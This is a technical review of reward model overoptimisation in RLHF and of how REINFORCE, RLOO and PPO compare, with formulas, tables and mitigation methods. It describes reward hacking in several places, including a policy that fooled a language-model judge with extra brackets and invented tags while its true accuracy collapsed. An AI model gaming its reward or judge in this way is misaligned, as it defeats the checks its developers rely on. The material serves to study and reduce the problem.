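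### How Gao and colleagues measured the decline

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in 2022, using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on 90,000 comparisons. Most runs had no KL penalty. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

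Gao and colleagues think true quality falls mainly because the policy starts to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better within that data, the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes longer answers than any in that data, and the extra length stops helping. Normally distributed random errors in the reward model do not explain the fall, because they only make true quality rise more slowly than the proxy reward.

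They found that one formula fitted the gold reward in all of these runs:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are constants fitted to the data. $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ determines how quickly moving further from the starting policy stops increasing $R$. It is not the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$.

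The derivative of $R$ is $\alpha-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d-\beta_{\text{RL}}$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*.$$

In an invented case with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when $d^*=e^{1.5}=4.48$, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. In the PPO runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the invented run peaks at step 200, it goes as follows.

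| Step | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 200 | 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 300 | 45 | 6.72 | 1.60 |
| 400 | 80 | 8.96 | 1.10 |
| 544 | 148 | 12.18 | 0 |

Training for 400 steps instead of 200 cuts the gold reward to 1.10, and by step 544 the policy is no better than it was before training.

The shape of the curve around the peak does not depend on the two constants. The gold reward at $c$ times the peak distance is $c\,(1-\log c)$ times its maximum. Stopping 25% short of the peak distance or 25% past it loses only about 3% of the gain. Stopping at half the peak distance loses 15%, and continuing to twice that distance loses 39%, so a developer who is unsure should err on the side of stopping early.

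### How far to trust the formula

The formula describes the data, and Gao and colleagues chose it after trying several others. It cannot be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. They tested the matching formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, $d(\alpha-\beta_{\text{bon}}d)$, more strictly, choosing it from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirming it up to $n=60{,}000$.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Under a quadratic in $d$, training to twice the peak distance would wipe out the whole gain, compared with 39% of it under the formula.

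In the same experiments, runs with weak KL constraints did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so a single pass is not a safe default, at least for these methods.

Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating to more capable models. Their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and a policy that could do so might not follow the same curve.

### What moves the peak

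The peak came later with larger reward models. In the PPO runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small change in $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ has a large effect on the peak because $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ appears in an exponent. In the invented case, lowering it from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.79 to 2.24. For the same reason, a small error in the fitted constants can put the predicted stopping point far from the real one.

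More comparisons also helped, provided they were new. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models predicted preferences barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Repeating the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the one with 1.2 billion, though it gained less because it started from a higher level. It also moved less per step, so it took more steps to reach the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models were less prone to overoptimisation under DPO. The two results are compatible because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

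### Does a KL penalty do more than early stopping?

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, which measured quality. The higher proxy reward is expected, because the optimum of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence. A stronger penalty also made the run settle at a smaller divergence, but stopping earlier would have achieved the same.

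They cautioned that this result could be very sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO already limits how fast the policy changes, which slowed the growth of the KL divergence in their runs. They did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. Plain REINFORCE has no such limit, so an explicit penalty may matter more for it.

Lambert takes the opposite view, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence but may require more training steps to reach it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the penalty has an additional effect. They used REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline to train Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions, with reward models trained on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. They stopped every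 run early based on its win rate during training. The table shows final win rates against reference responses, again judged by GPT-4.1 nano.

| Training method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

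The KL penalty added 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points to what early stopping achieved alone. It should have added nothing if the two were equivalent. The comparison is slightly biased towards the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues tried several penalty coefficients and had nothing similar to tune in the unregularised runs. They also put the penalty in the loss, where its gradient can differ from that of a penalty in the reward. Still, the penalty helped at all three sizes, and at 1.5B they repeated the whole pipeline with three separately trained starting models and reward models.

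The penalty's benefit depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. On school mathematics problems with checkable answers, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. When a small language model replaced the answer checker as judge, the 1.5B policy trained without a penalty learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, its true accuracy rose to 55.5% instead.

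*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty keeps the policy in a smaller region, but training still maximises the same flawed reward there. At the usual coefficients, the region is also large. The penalty replaces early stopping only if $\beta$ is high enough for the run to converge before the gold reward peaks.

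### How much training can the comparisons support?

A reward model can guide the policy only as far as its training data allows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how this limit depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of the starting policy can then raise the gold reward by at most

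$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from the KL divergence. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by $\Delta$ requires a divergence of at least $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, so a divergence of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and it contains no information about other responses. The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues proved that well-chosen comparisons can achieve gains of this order, even with noisy labels.

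The result suggests stopping training when the KL divergence reaches about $\log(pM)$. With 100,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, this limit is 7.6 nats. A million comparisons raise it to 9.9 nats but increase the largest possible gain by only 14%, so ten times as much data justifies only slightly more training.

They tested the predicted effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the peak gold reward with an $R^2$ of 0.992. $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, while $\sqrt M$ and $M$ reached only 0.803 and 0.571. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$. The experiments are strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

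They used best-of-$n$ sampling and policy tilting instead of training policies. Policy tilting reweights a fixed set of 8,192 responses per prompt to approximate the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Policy gradients use many more nats for the same improvement. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the first reward model learned from labels on only 1,000 prompts, for which the second limit is at most 7.6 nats, but the gold reward in the PPO runs did not fall below its zero level until about 200 nats. The formula is therefore not a good reason to stop a REINFORCE run at 7.6 nats.

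The theory also explains why gains run out, but not why the gold reward falls. The proof that the gains are achievable assumes an ideal reward model, whose score is the expected gold reward given the data. Training longer against such a model would never lower the gold reward on average, so the fall comes from the errors of real reward models.

### Deciding when to stop

Developers usually monitor the run and stop it early. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the normal way to pick a point on the training trajectory. To decide when to stop, developers need people, or a judge other than the training reward model, to evaluate the model's responses to held-out prompts at regular intervals.

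Because of sampling error, a single lower win rate on a few hundred prompts is weak evidence of decline. It makes sense to wait for several low measurements and then go back to a checkpoint from before the drop.

A KL limit can be a second check once earlier runs have shown where quality peaks. The limit applies only to runs with the same training method and a similar reward model. A developer who collects far more comparisons or switches from PPO to REINFORCE has to measure the peak again.

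A rise in the gradient norm, which trainers usually record anyway, may be a warning that the policy is exploiting errors in the reward. In the mathematics runs with a language-model judge, Ackermann and colleagues saw the norm rise as the policy began to fool the judge. However, the norm also jumped in healthy runs when the reward was rising quickly, and it might stay low if the reward model overrated a whole style of answer evenly. A rise is therefore a good reason to run the judge, but it isn't enough by itself to justify stopping.

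### Refreshing the reward model

If the policy has moved beyond the reward model's training data, the obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of its new responses and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total gain is

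$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d+\beta_{\text{RL}}\log k).$$

In the invented case, splitting the distance of 4.48 into two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to 3.04, and four rounds would raise it to 4.28. This prediction assumes that the constants stay the same and that distances add up. It must fail for large $k$, because each round then covers a distance near zero, where the formula does not hold.

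Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with PPO on a policy with 410 million weights, using eight random seeds for most methods. In each round, a gold model labelled new responses from the latest policy. The gold reward improved from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained in every version.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, also did much better than a single round. So fresh responses help even when the dataset does not grow, and a larger dataset helps further.

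The starting point of each round mattered even more. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was most reliable. When the policy continued from the end of the previous round, its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights gave steady improvement but could not recover the most overoptimised runs.

This result counts against the prediction, which assumes that each round continues from the last. It shows that a new reward model may not repair a policy that has already trained too long. But every round ran for 6,000 PPO steps, long enough to overoptimise, so the experiment did not test what happens when each round stops near its peak.

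### Combining several reward models

Separately trained reward models make somewhat different errors, so a response that exploits one may not exploit the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining them for this reason, and because making a single reward model larger is not always feasible. If three models score a response at 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3 and the minimum is 1. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the minimum is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. However, if even one model underrates a good response, the minimum can be too low.

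Measured gains from ensembles of reward models are mixed. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. When the models had 70 million weights, using their mean score worked no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million weights, using either the mean or the minimum score came close to the results of training one reward model on all the data. An ensemble also takes more compute, because every member has to score every response.

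*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids the extra scoring by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. This works because the models all start from the same pretrained network. In summarisation experiments, averaging more models, up to ten, raised the gold reward and delayed its collapse. A policy trained against an averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training comparisons, so human readers might see a smaller difference. The policies were trained with a variant of REINFORCE, so this result is more relevant to simple policy gradients than the PPO experiments are.

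### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues extended REINFORCE training by replacing the reference policy, from which the KL penalty measures drift, with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold model with 8 billion weights as both labeller and judge. The table shows win rates against reference summaries.

| Reference policy | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
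|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reset during training | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the models and nothing for the fourth. They did no better overall than a fixed penalty on the general instructions in the earlier table, so the benefit depends on the task. Resets also take many more gradient steps.

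Lowering $\beta$ with a fixed reference did not match the resets at any value tried, although in theory resets should only weaken the penalty. If each stage reached its optimum, it would multiply the previous stage's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $i$ stages the policy would be the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of $\beta/i$.

Their explanation is that the training between resets matters. With resets they used penalty coefficients of 0.2 to 0.4, several times higher than the 0.03 to 0.10 they tried with a fixed reference. Within each stage the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. The gradient norm then fell, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses, so the next stage could start where the reward model was more reliable. If this is right, a flat reward curve does not always mean training should stop, because continuing under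 a strong penalty can prepare the policy for further training.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularisation, the last row in the table of general instructions, is meant to produce the same effect directly. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, the reward model is wrong about at least one of them, because their true quality must be similar. A narrow peak in the reward is therefore probably an error. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective, which steers the policy towards flatter regions.

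The trainer computes the gradient, takes a tiny trial step, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update. In the mathematics experiments, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

Gradient regularisation without a KL penalty beat the KL penalty by 1.6 points at both 0.5B and 1.5B and by 6.4 points at 3B. It helped most when the reward model was weak. The theoretical argument assumes continuous actions, for which a small change is easy to define, so the main evidence for text is these experiments. The method also doesn't protect against broad, flat errors.

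### Averaging the policy's weights

WARP trains with a variant of REINFORCE and combines a moving reference policy with averaging. In each run, the reference is a moving average of the policy's own weights, which shifts by 1% towards the current weights at every step. The KL penalty therefore starts strict and gradually loosens. WARP merges the final weights of several such runs, all started from the same model. It then moves the merged weights partway back towards the starting model, which gives up some reward for a lower KL divergence. The result can serve as the starting point for another round.

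Ramé and colleagues report that WARP gave Gemma 7B higher rewards at the same KL divergence, and better quality than other open models. The first result is weak evidence against overoptimisation because the scores came from the reward model itself. In the 2022 PPO experiments, the KL penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but not the gold reward. WARP also takes a lot of compute because every round requires several complete training runs.

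## Do simple policy gradient methods do better than PPO?

REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) has matched or beaten PPO in several comparisons that used a reward model. The gap ranges from almost nothing to 32 points of win rate, and much of it seems to depend on how well the PPO run went. PPO has more settings to get right, needs more memory, and relies on a value network whose errors can misdirect policy updates. The case for plain REINFORCE, with one response per prompt, is weaker than for RLOO.

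### Why PPO's extra machinery might be unnecessary

Ahmadian and colleagues made the best-known case for simple methods in 2024. PPO comes from robotics and games, where training usually starts from a random policy and one bad update can ruin it. A language model has already been through pretraining and fine-tuning, so they argue that the drawbacks of PPO's protections against bad updates outweigh the benefits.

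Ahmadian and colleagues measured how a fine-tuned Llama 7B spreads its probability over the next token. After the first token of a response, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 had more than 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They expect large, noisy updates to be rare because so few tokens are plausible. Earlier studies had found REINFORCE too noisy for generating text, but Ahmadian and colleagues attribute those failures to policies that started from random or weak weights.

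This concentration reduces the noise only moderately. For one token, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the model's logits has an average squared norm of $1-\sum_v\pi(v)^2$. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, this would be almost 1. The sum of squares is at least the square of the top token's probability and at most that probability. If the top token has a probability of 60% on average, the average squared norm is therefore between 0.40 and 0.64, which is 1.6 to 2.5 times smaller than with equally likely tokens. The number of possible responses also remains very large. If the top token had a probability of exactly 60% at every step, the most likely response of 50 tokens would have a probability of about one in 120 billion.

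Their test of $\lambda$ gives better evidence. Reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, where errors in the value network cause no bias. Lower values of $\lambda$ rely heavily on that network. If the score arrives with token $T$, it enters the advantage of token $t$ with a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$. At the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, that weight is only 8% for the first of 50 tokens and below 0.01% for the first of 200, so the rest has to come from the value network.

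Clipping, PPO's limit on large changes in probability, took effect less than 5% of the time on average in every combination of dataset and model. Turning it off for both the policy and the value network did not hurt learning. Removing the probability ratio as well and setting $\lambda=1$, which turns PPO into REINFORCE with a learned baseline, slightly increased the reward.

Clipping could have little effect in these runs because they took only two gradient steps on each batch. At the first step, the policy is still the one that generated the responses, so every ratio is 1 apart from rounding errors. The experiment shows that clipping is unnecessary when a trainer takes few steps on each batch, but not whether it is also unnecessary with the four passes over each batch that other PPO recipes use.

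The experiments with $\lambda$ and clipping also measured only training reward, and both used Llama 7B on assistant dialogues. PPO did worst in this setting in the main comparison, so the results might differ in a PPO run that went better.

### The main comparison

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B for 600 steps on Reddit summaries and for 393 steps on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They also trained Llama 7B on the dialogues for two passes through the prompts. Within each setting, all methods that need a reward model used the same one. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

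| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, four responses | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| REINFORCE, learned baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

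RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. But on the dialogues, nearly every other method also beat PPO by a wide margin. DPO, which does no reinforcement learning, beat it there by 9.8 and 29.9 points, and also beat both one-response versions of REINFORCE.

Each method in the table differs from the next in one or two respects, so we can split the gap between PPO and RLOO into parts. Going from PPO to REINFORCE with a learned baseline removes clipping and the bias from the value network. The next change drops the value network and treats the whole response as one action. The last change adds more responses per prompt.

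| Change | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO to REINFORCE with learned baseline | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| Learned baseline to moving average, one action | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Moving average to RLOO with four responses | +7.2 | +5.8 | +8.8 |
| Total | +10.3 | +14.5 | +32.1 |

The values in the middle row are all small, which supports the claim that modelling partial responses is unnecessary. The other two rows vary by task. On summaries, 70% of RLOO's lead came with the extra responses, while with Llama, 63% came from removing parts of PPO. Clipping made little difference in the separate test, so the value network's bias would have to explain most of those 20 points, unless something else went wrong in the PPO run.

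### Did PPO get a fair test?

The Llama result is the easiest to doubt because PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, about a quarter of the length of RLOO's. When a user asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model's whole answer was "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model began with the same sentence, then explained the cause and advised the user to stretch gradually.

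GPT-4 was instructed to judge dialogues by which response was more helpful, which put one-sentence answers at a disadvantage. For summaries, it was instructed to judge precision and concision, and PPO was much closer to the other methods. PPO's test reward was also lower, so the judge's preference for fuller answers does not fully explain the 32-point gap. This PPO run probably failed in a way that better settings could have fixed, so the gap is weak evidence about PPO at its best.

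Ahmadian and colleagues tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for PPO, and added $2\times10^{-5}$ for RLOO. PPO's smaller search is a common complaint about the comparison, but the extra value made no difference because they ended up using $10^{-6}$ for every method. A more serious problem is that $10^{-6}$ was the lowest rate they tried, so an even lower one might do better. They also report no search over PPO's other settings for the main comparison, such as the number of steps per batch or the value network's own learning rate.

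RLOO also trained on more text, since with four responses per prompt it used four times as many responses as PPO over the same number of steps. One-response REINFORCE is a fairer comparison, and its moving-average version led PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 3.2 to 20.3 points, which does not quite match its table.) The 3.1-point lead, on summaries, is within the ±4 points expected from sampling error if the two sets of 1,000 verdicts were independent. PPO can also use several responses per prompt, as it did in the experiments by Hou and colleagues.

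Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study overoptimisation or check the win rates against human preferences. A method that raises the reward faster may also start to overoptimise sooner, so a comparison after a fixed number of steps can favour the slower method. Win rates mostly followed test rewards in these runs, which suggests that overoptimisation had not gone far. The exception was Pythia on dialogues, where RLOO did 3.9 points better with two responses than with four. This could be an early sign of overoptimisation, or it could be chance.

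### What happens with a carefully built PPO

PPO is easy to implement slightly wrong. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts and lists more than 20 details that matter. For example, many trainers use the same token to mark the end of a response and to pad short responses to a common length. The software then ignores the end marker during fine-tuning, so the model never learns to stop. Another detail is to turn off dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If it stays on, the model gives the same text a different probability each time. The probability ratios then differ from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

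With these details in place, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, using four random seeds per size. They used the same learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, for fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, and did not tune it. Win rates rose with model size, and the two larger models beat a 1.3-billion-weight model released by OpenAI. PPO can therefore work well on the same task and model family that Ahmadian and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues did not train with RLOO, so their results alone do not show which method is better.

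Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) provides the missing comparison, using the fine-tuned models and reward models from that project. Its engineers built an RLOO trainer on top of a PPO trainer that followed the same recipe. GPT-4 judged RLOO competitive with PPO. The earlier 10-point lead disappeared, and there was no sign of a failed PPO run. RLOO used 50% to 70% less GPU memory than PPO. It was twice as fast at 1 billion weights and up to three times as fast at 6.9 billion.

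In this replication, the 6.9-billion-weight model trained using RLOO with two responses per prompt won 78.7% of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 74.2% in the original paper. The 4.5-point difference between the two RLOO implementations is larger than the gap the original paper reported between PPO and one-response REINFORCE on the same task. The starting models and reward models also differed, so the trainer's code may not be the cause.

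*REBEL*, which introduced a method that fits differences in reward by regression, compared PPO and RLOO on Reddit summaries. Using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, *REBEL* reports that PPO, RLOO with four responses and the new method had the highest win rates, which were comparable. REINFORCE used less time and memory but did not reach the same quality. Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite order for PPO and one-response REINFORCE. Since *REBEL*'s developers were proposing a third method, they had no obvious reason to favour either PPO or RLOO.

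These results suggest that PPO did worse on summaries mostly because of its implementation, its settings and the number of responses. RLOO's lower computing requirements are a more dependable advantage on this task than any difference in quality.

### Rounding errors and clipping

Hugging Face also found a numerical problem that complicates the argument about clipping. Many trainers store numbers in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and the rounding adds to the mismatch between generation and training. In one example, the ratios between the token probabilities from generation and training should all have been exactly 1, but they had a standard deviation of 0.05.

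PPO calculates a ratio for each token, so errors of this size rarely take it outside the permitted range of 0.8 to 1.2. Hugging Face's RLOO trainer also used PPO's clipped loss, but with a single ratio for the whole response, which multiplies the errors of all its tokens together. In the same example, one response of about ten tokens had a ratio of 12.2, and clipping removed its gradient. In practice, clipping removed the gradient on about 3% of the data for PPO and 20% to 40% for RLOO.

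A rough calculation gives a similar result. If each token's error is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.05, the log ratio for a 50-token response has a standard deviation of about 0.35. About 57% of responses would then fall outside the clipping range. Clipping blocks only updates that would push the ratio further out, which is about half of these cases, so RLOO would lose roughly 28% of its gradients because of rounding alone.

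The losses did not grow noticeably when the engineers took more gradient steps per batch, which also suggests that rounding was the cause. The share of clipped data is therefore a poor measure of how far the policy has moved since it generated the responses. Some of the clipping that Ahmadian and colleagues observed may also have been rounding error, which would strengthen their view that the policy changed slowly. Adding a whole-response clip to RLOO as a precaution can discard much of the data. The plain REINFORCE loss avoids this because it has no clip, although the rounding mismatch remains.

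### A much larger gap at 70 billion weights

The strongest result against PPO comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang et al.), which compared the REINFORCE run that produced Nemotron with a PPO run that used the same starting model (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct), prompts and reward model. The REINFORCE run sampled four responses per prompt and used a leave-one-out baseline, so it was effectively RLOO.

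| Measure | Starting model | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard, win rate | 55.7% | 58.6% | 85.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 38.1% | 43.8% | 57.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.22 | 8.74 | 8.98 |
| Mean response length, characters | 1,729 | 1,843 | 2,200 |

REINFORCE gained 29.3 points on Arena Hard, while PPO gained 2.9, which is within sampling error. Longer responses probably account for part of the difference. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, REINFORCE led PPO by 13.8 points, about half its lead on Arena Hard.

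Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for PPO's results here. Wang and colleagues searched 75 combinations of settings for PPO (five learning rates, five KL coefficients and three batch sizes) but only eight for REINFORCE, because they found PPO more sensitive to its settings. They also started the value network from the reward model, warmed it up for 30 steps, and ran PPO twice, starting the second round from the best checkpoint of the first. They saved a checkpoint every two steps because training was unstable. However, the grid did not include $\lambda$, which Ahmadian and colleagues found to be the most important setting.

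Wang and colleagues suspect that the value network caused the difference by adding bias and instability, which agrees with the earlier experiments on $\lambda$. But they also sampled four times as many responses per training step for REINFORCE as for PPO, and they did not run PPO with four responses per prompt or REINFORCE with one. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from the value network and how much from the extra data.

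REINFORCE also used more compute than PPO, taking 64 node-hours compared with 50 on machines with eight GPUs each. Hugging Face's finding that RLOO runs two to three times faster than PPO evidently does not apply to every setup. Dropping the value network saves memory and time, but generating four responses per prompt offsets some of this saving, and the total compute also depends on the number of steps.

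In the next paper in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) again obtained large gains on Arena Hard with RLOO. Training raised the score of the newer Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from 62.4% to 87.0%, or to 80.7% with the older reward model from the 2024 work. The earlier comparison had persuaded them to use RLOO, so they did not train with PPO, and the evidence for PPO's weak result at this scale still comes from one set of experiments.

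The score in their runs also depended heavily on the reward model. A third reward model, trained on comparisons in languages other than English, brought the score to only 69.8%. Changing the reward model and its matching prompts, while keeping the same algorithm and starting model, moved the score by 17.2 points. In the 2024 experiments, PPO with a weaker reward model scored 49.3% on Arena Hard, which was 9.3 points below PPO with the better one and below the starting model. A comparison of algorithms with one reward model may therefore not hold with another.

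### The Google benchmark

Spangher and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by giving every method the same budget. For each method, they tried three values of each of three settings, or 27 combinations per task. The project took more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. The table shows win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, according to judge models with 2 billion and 7 billion weights.

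| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogues, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogues, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| DPO (with new comparisons during training) | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 53% | 55% | 56% | 59% |

REINFORCE with a baseline had a win rate 7 to 12 points higher than PPO's, and even without a baseline its win rate was 5 to 8 points higher. With 200 test prompts, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of nearly 10 points if the verdicts are independent, so any one of these gaps could be mostly chance. All the gaps favor REINFORCE, but the two judges scored the same trained models, so they do not provide independent evidence.

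The judge adds more uncertainty. If it is 70% accurate, as estimated, and errs equally in both directions, even a model that always gave the better response would have a measured win rate of only about 70%. GRPO's 75% is above that limit, so the result was partly due to luck, the judge was more accurate than estimated, or the judge's errors favoured the trained model.

The actor-critic method also learns a value network but doesn't use PPO's clipping, and it scored almost the same as PPO. This is consistent with the value network being the cause of the poor results. Spangher and colleagues prefer the explanation that PPO's limit on each update, combined with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, may restrict the policy too much. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that clipping rarely takes effect when the policy changes slowly, and it would not explain why actor-critic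 did about as badly without clipping.

Equal budgets also do not guarantee equally good tuning. The search covered the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the sampling temperature for PPO and both versions of REINFORCE. These are most of REINFORCE's settings, but PPO also depends on $\lambda$, the clipping range, the number of passes over each batch and the training of its value network, none of which the search varied. PPO's best temperature was 2 on two of the three tasks, while REINFORCE always did best at 1. PPO's best learning rate was $10^{-7}$ on two tasks, a tenth of the rate Ahmadian and colleagues used. REINFORCE did best at $10^{-7}$ on all three tasks, so the rate in the earlier study may have been too high for both methods.

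A developer with a limited budget may still care more about this kind of result than about PPO's best possible performance, because a method that needs a much larger search to reach the same quality uses more of that budget. But the benchmark's policies and main reward model had only 2 billion weights, and Spangher and colleagues warn that larger systems may behave differently. They also say that concentrating on one algorithm could give better results than their broad survey did.

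### The case for PPO

Much of the case for well-tuned PPO comes from comparisons with DPO. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert describes how his team tested whether PPO could work as well in open research as people in industry said it did. Private conversations had suggested that PPO beat DPO by well over 5% on average, although nobody specified on which tests. His team's PPO implementation beat DPO by 1.2 points on Llama 2 13B with the same preference data.

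That is a modest gain. Before switching algorithms, the team had applied DPO to an older dataset, which added 1.3 points to the starting model, and then to a better dataset, which added 2.9. Neither a reward model with 70 billion weights nor more reasoning prompts reliably improved PPO further. The team also had less success with PPO on other base models. Interconnects adds that the PPO models scored well on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval but were still too wordy.

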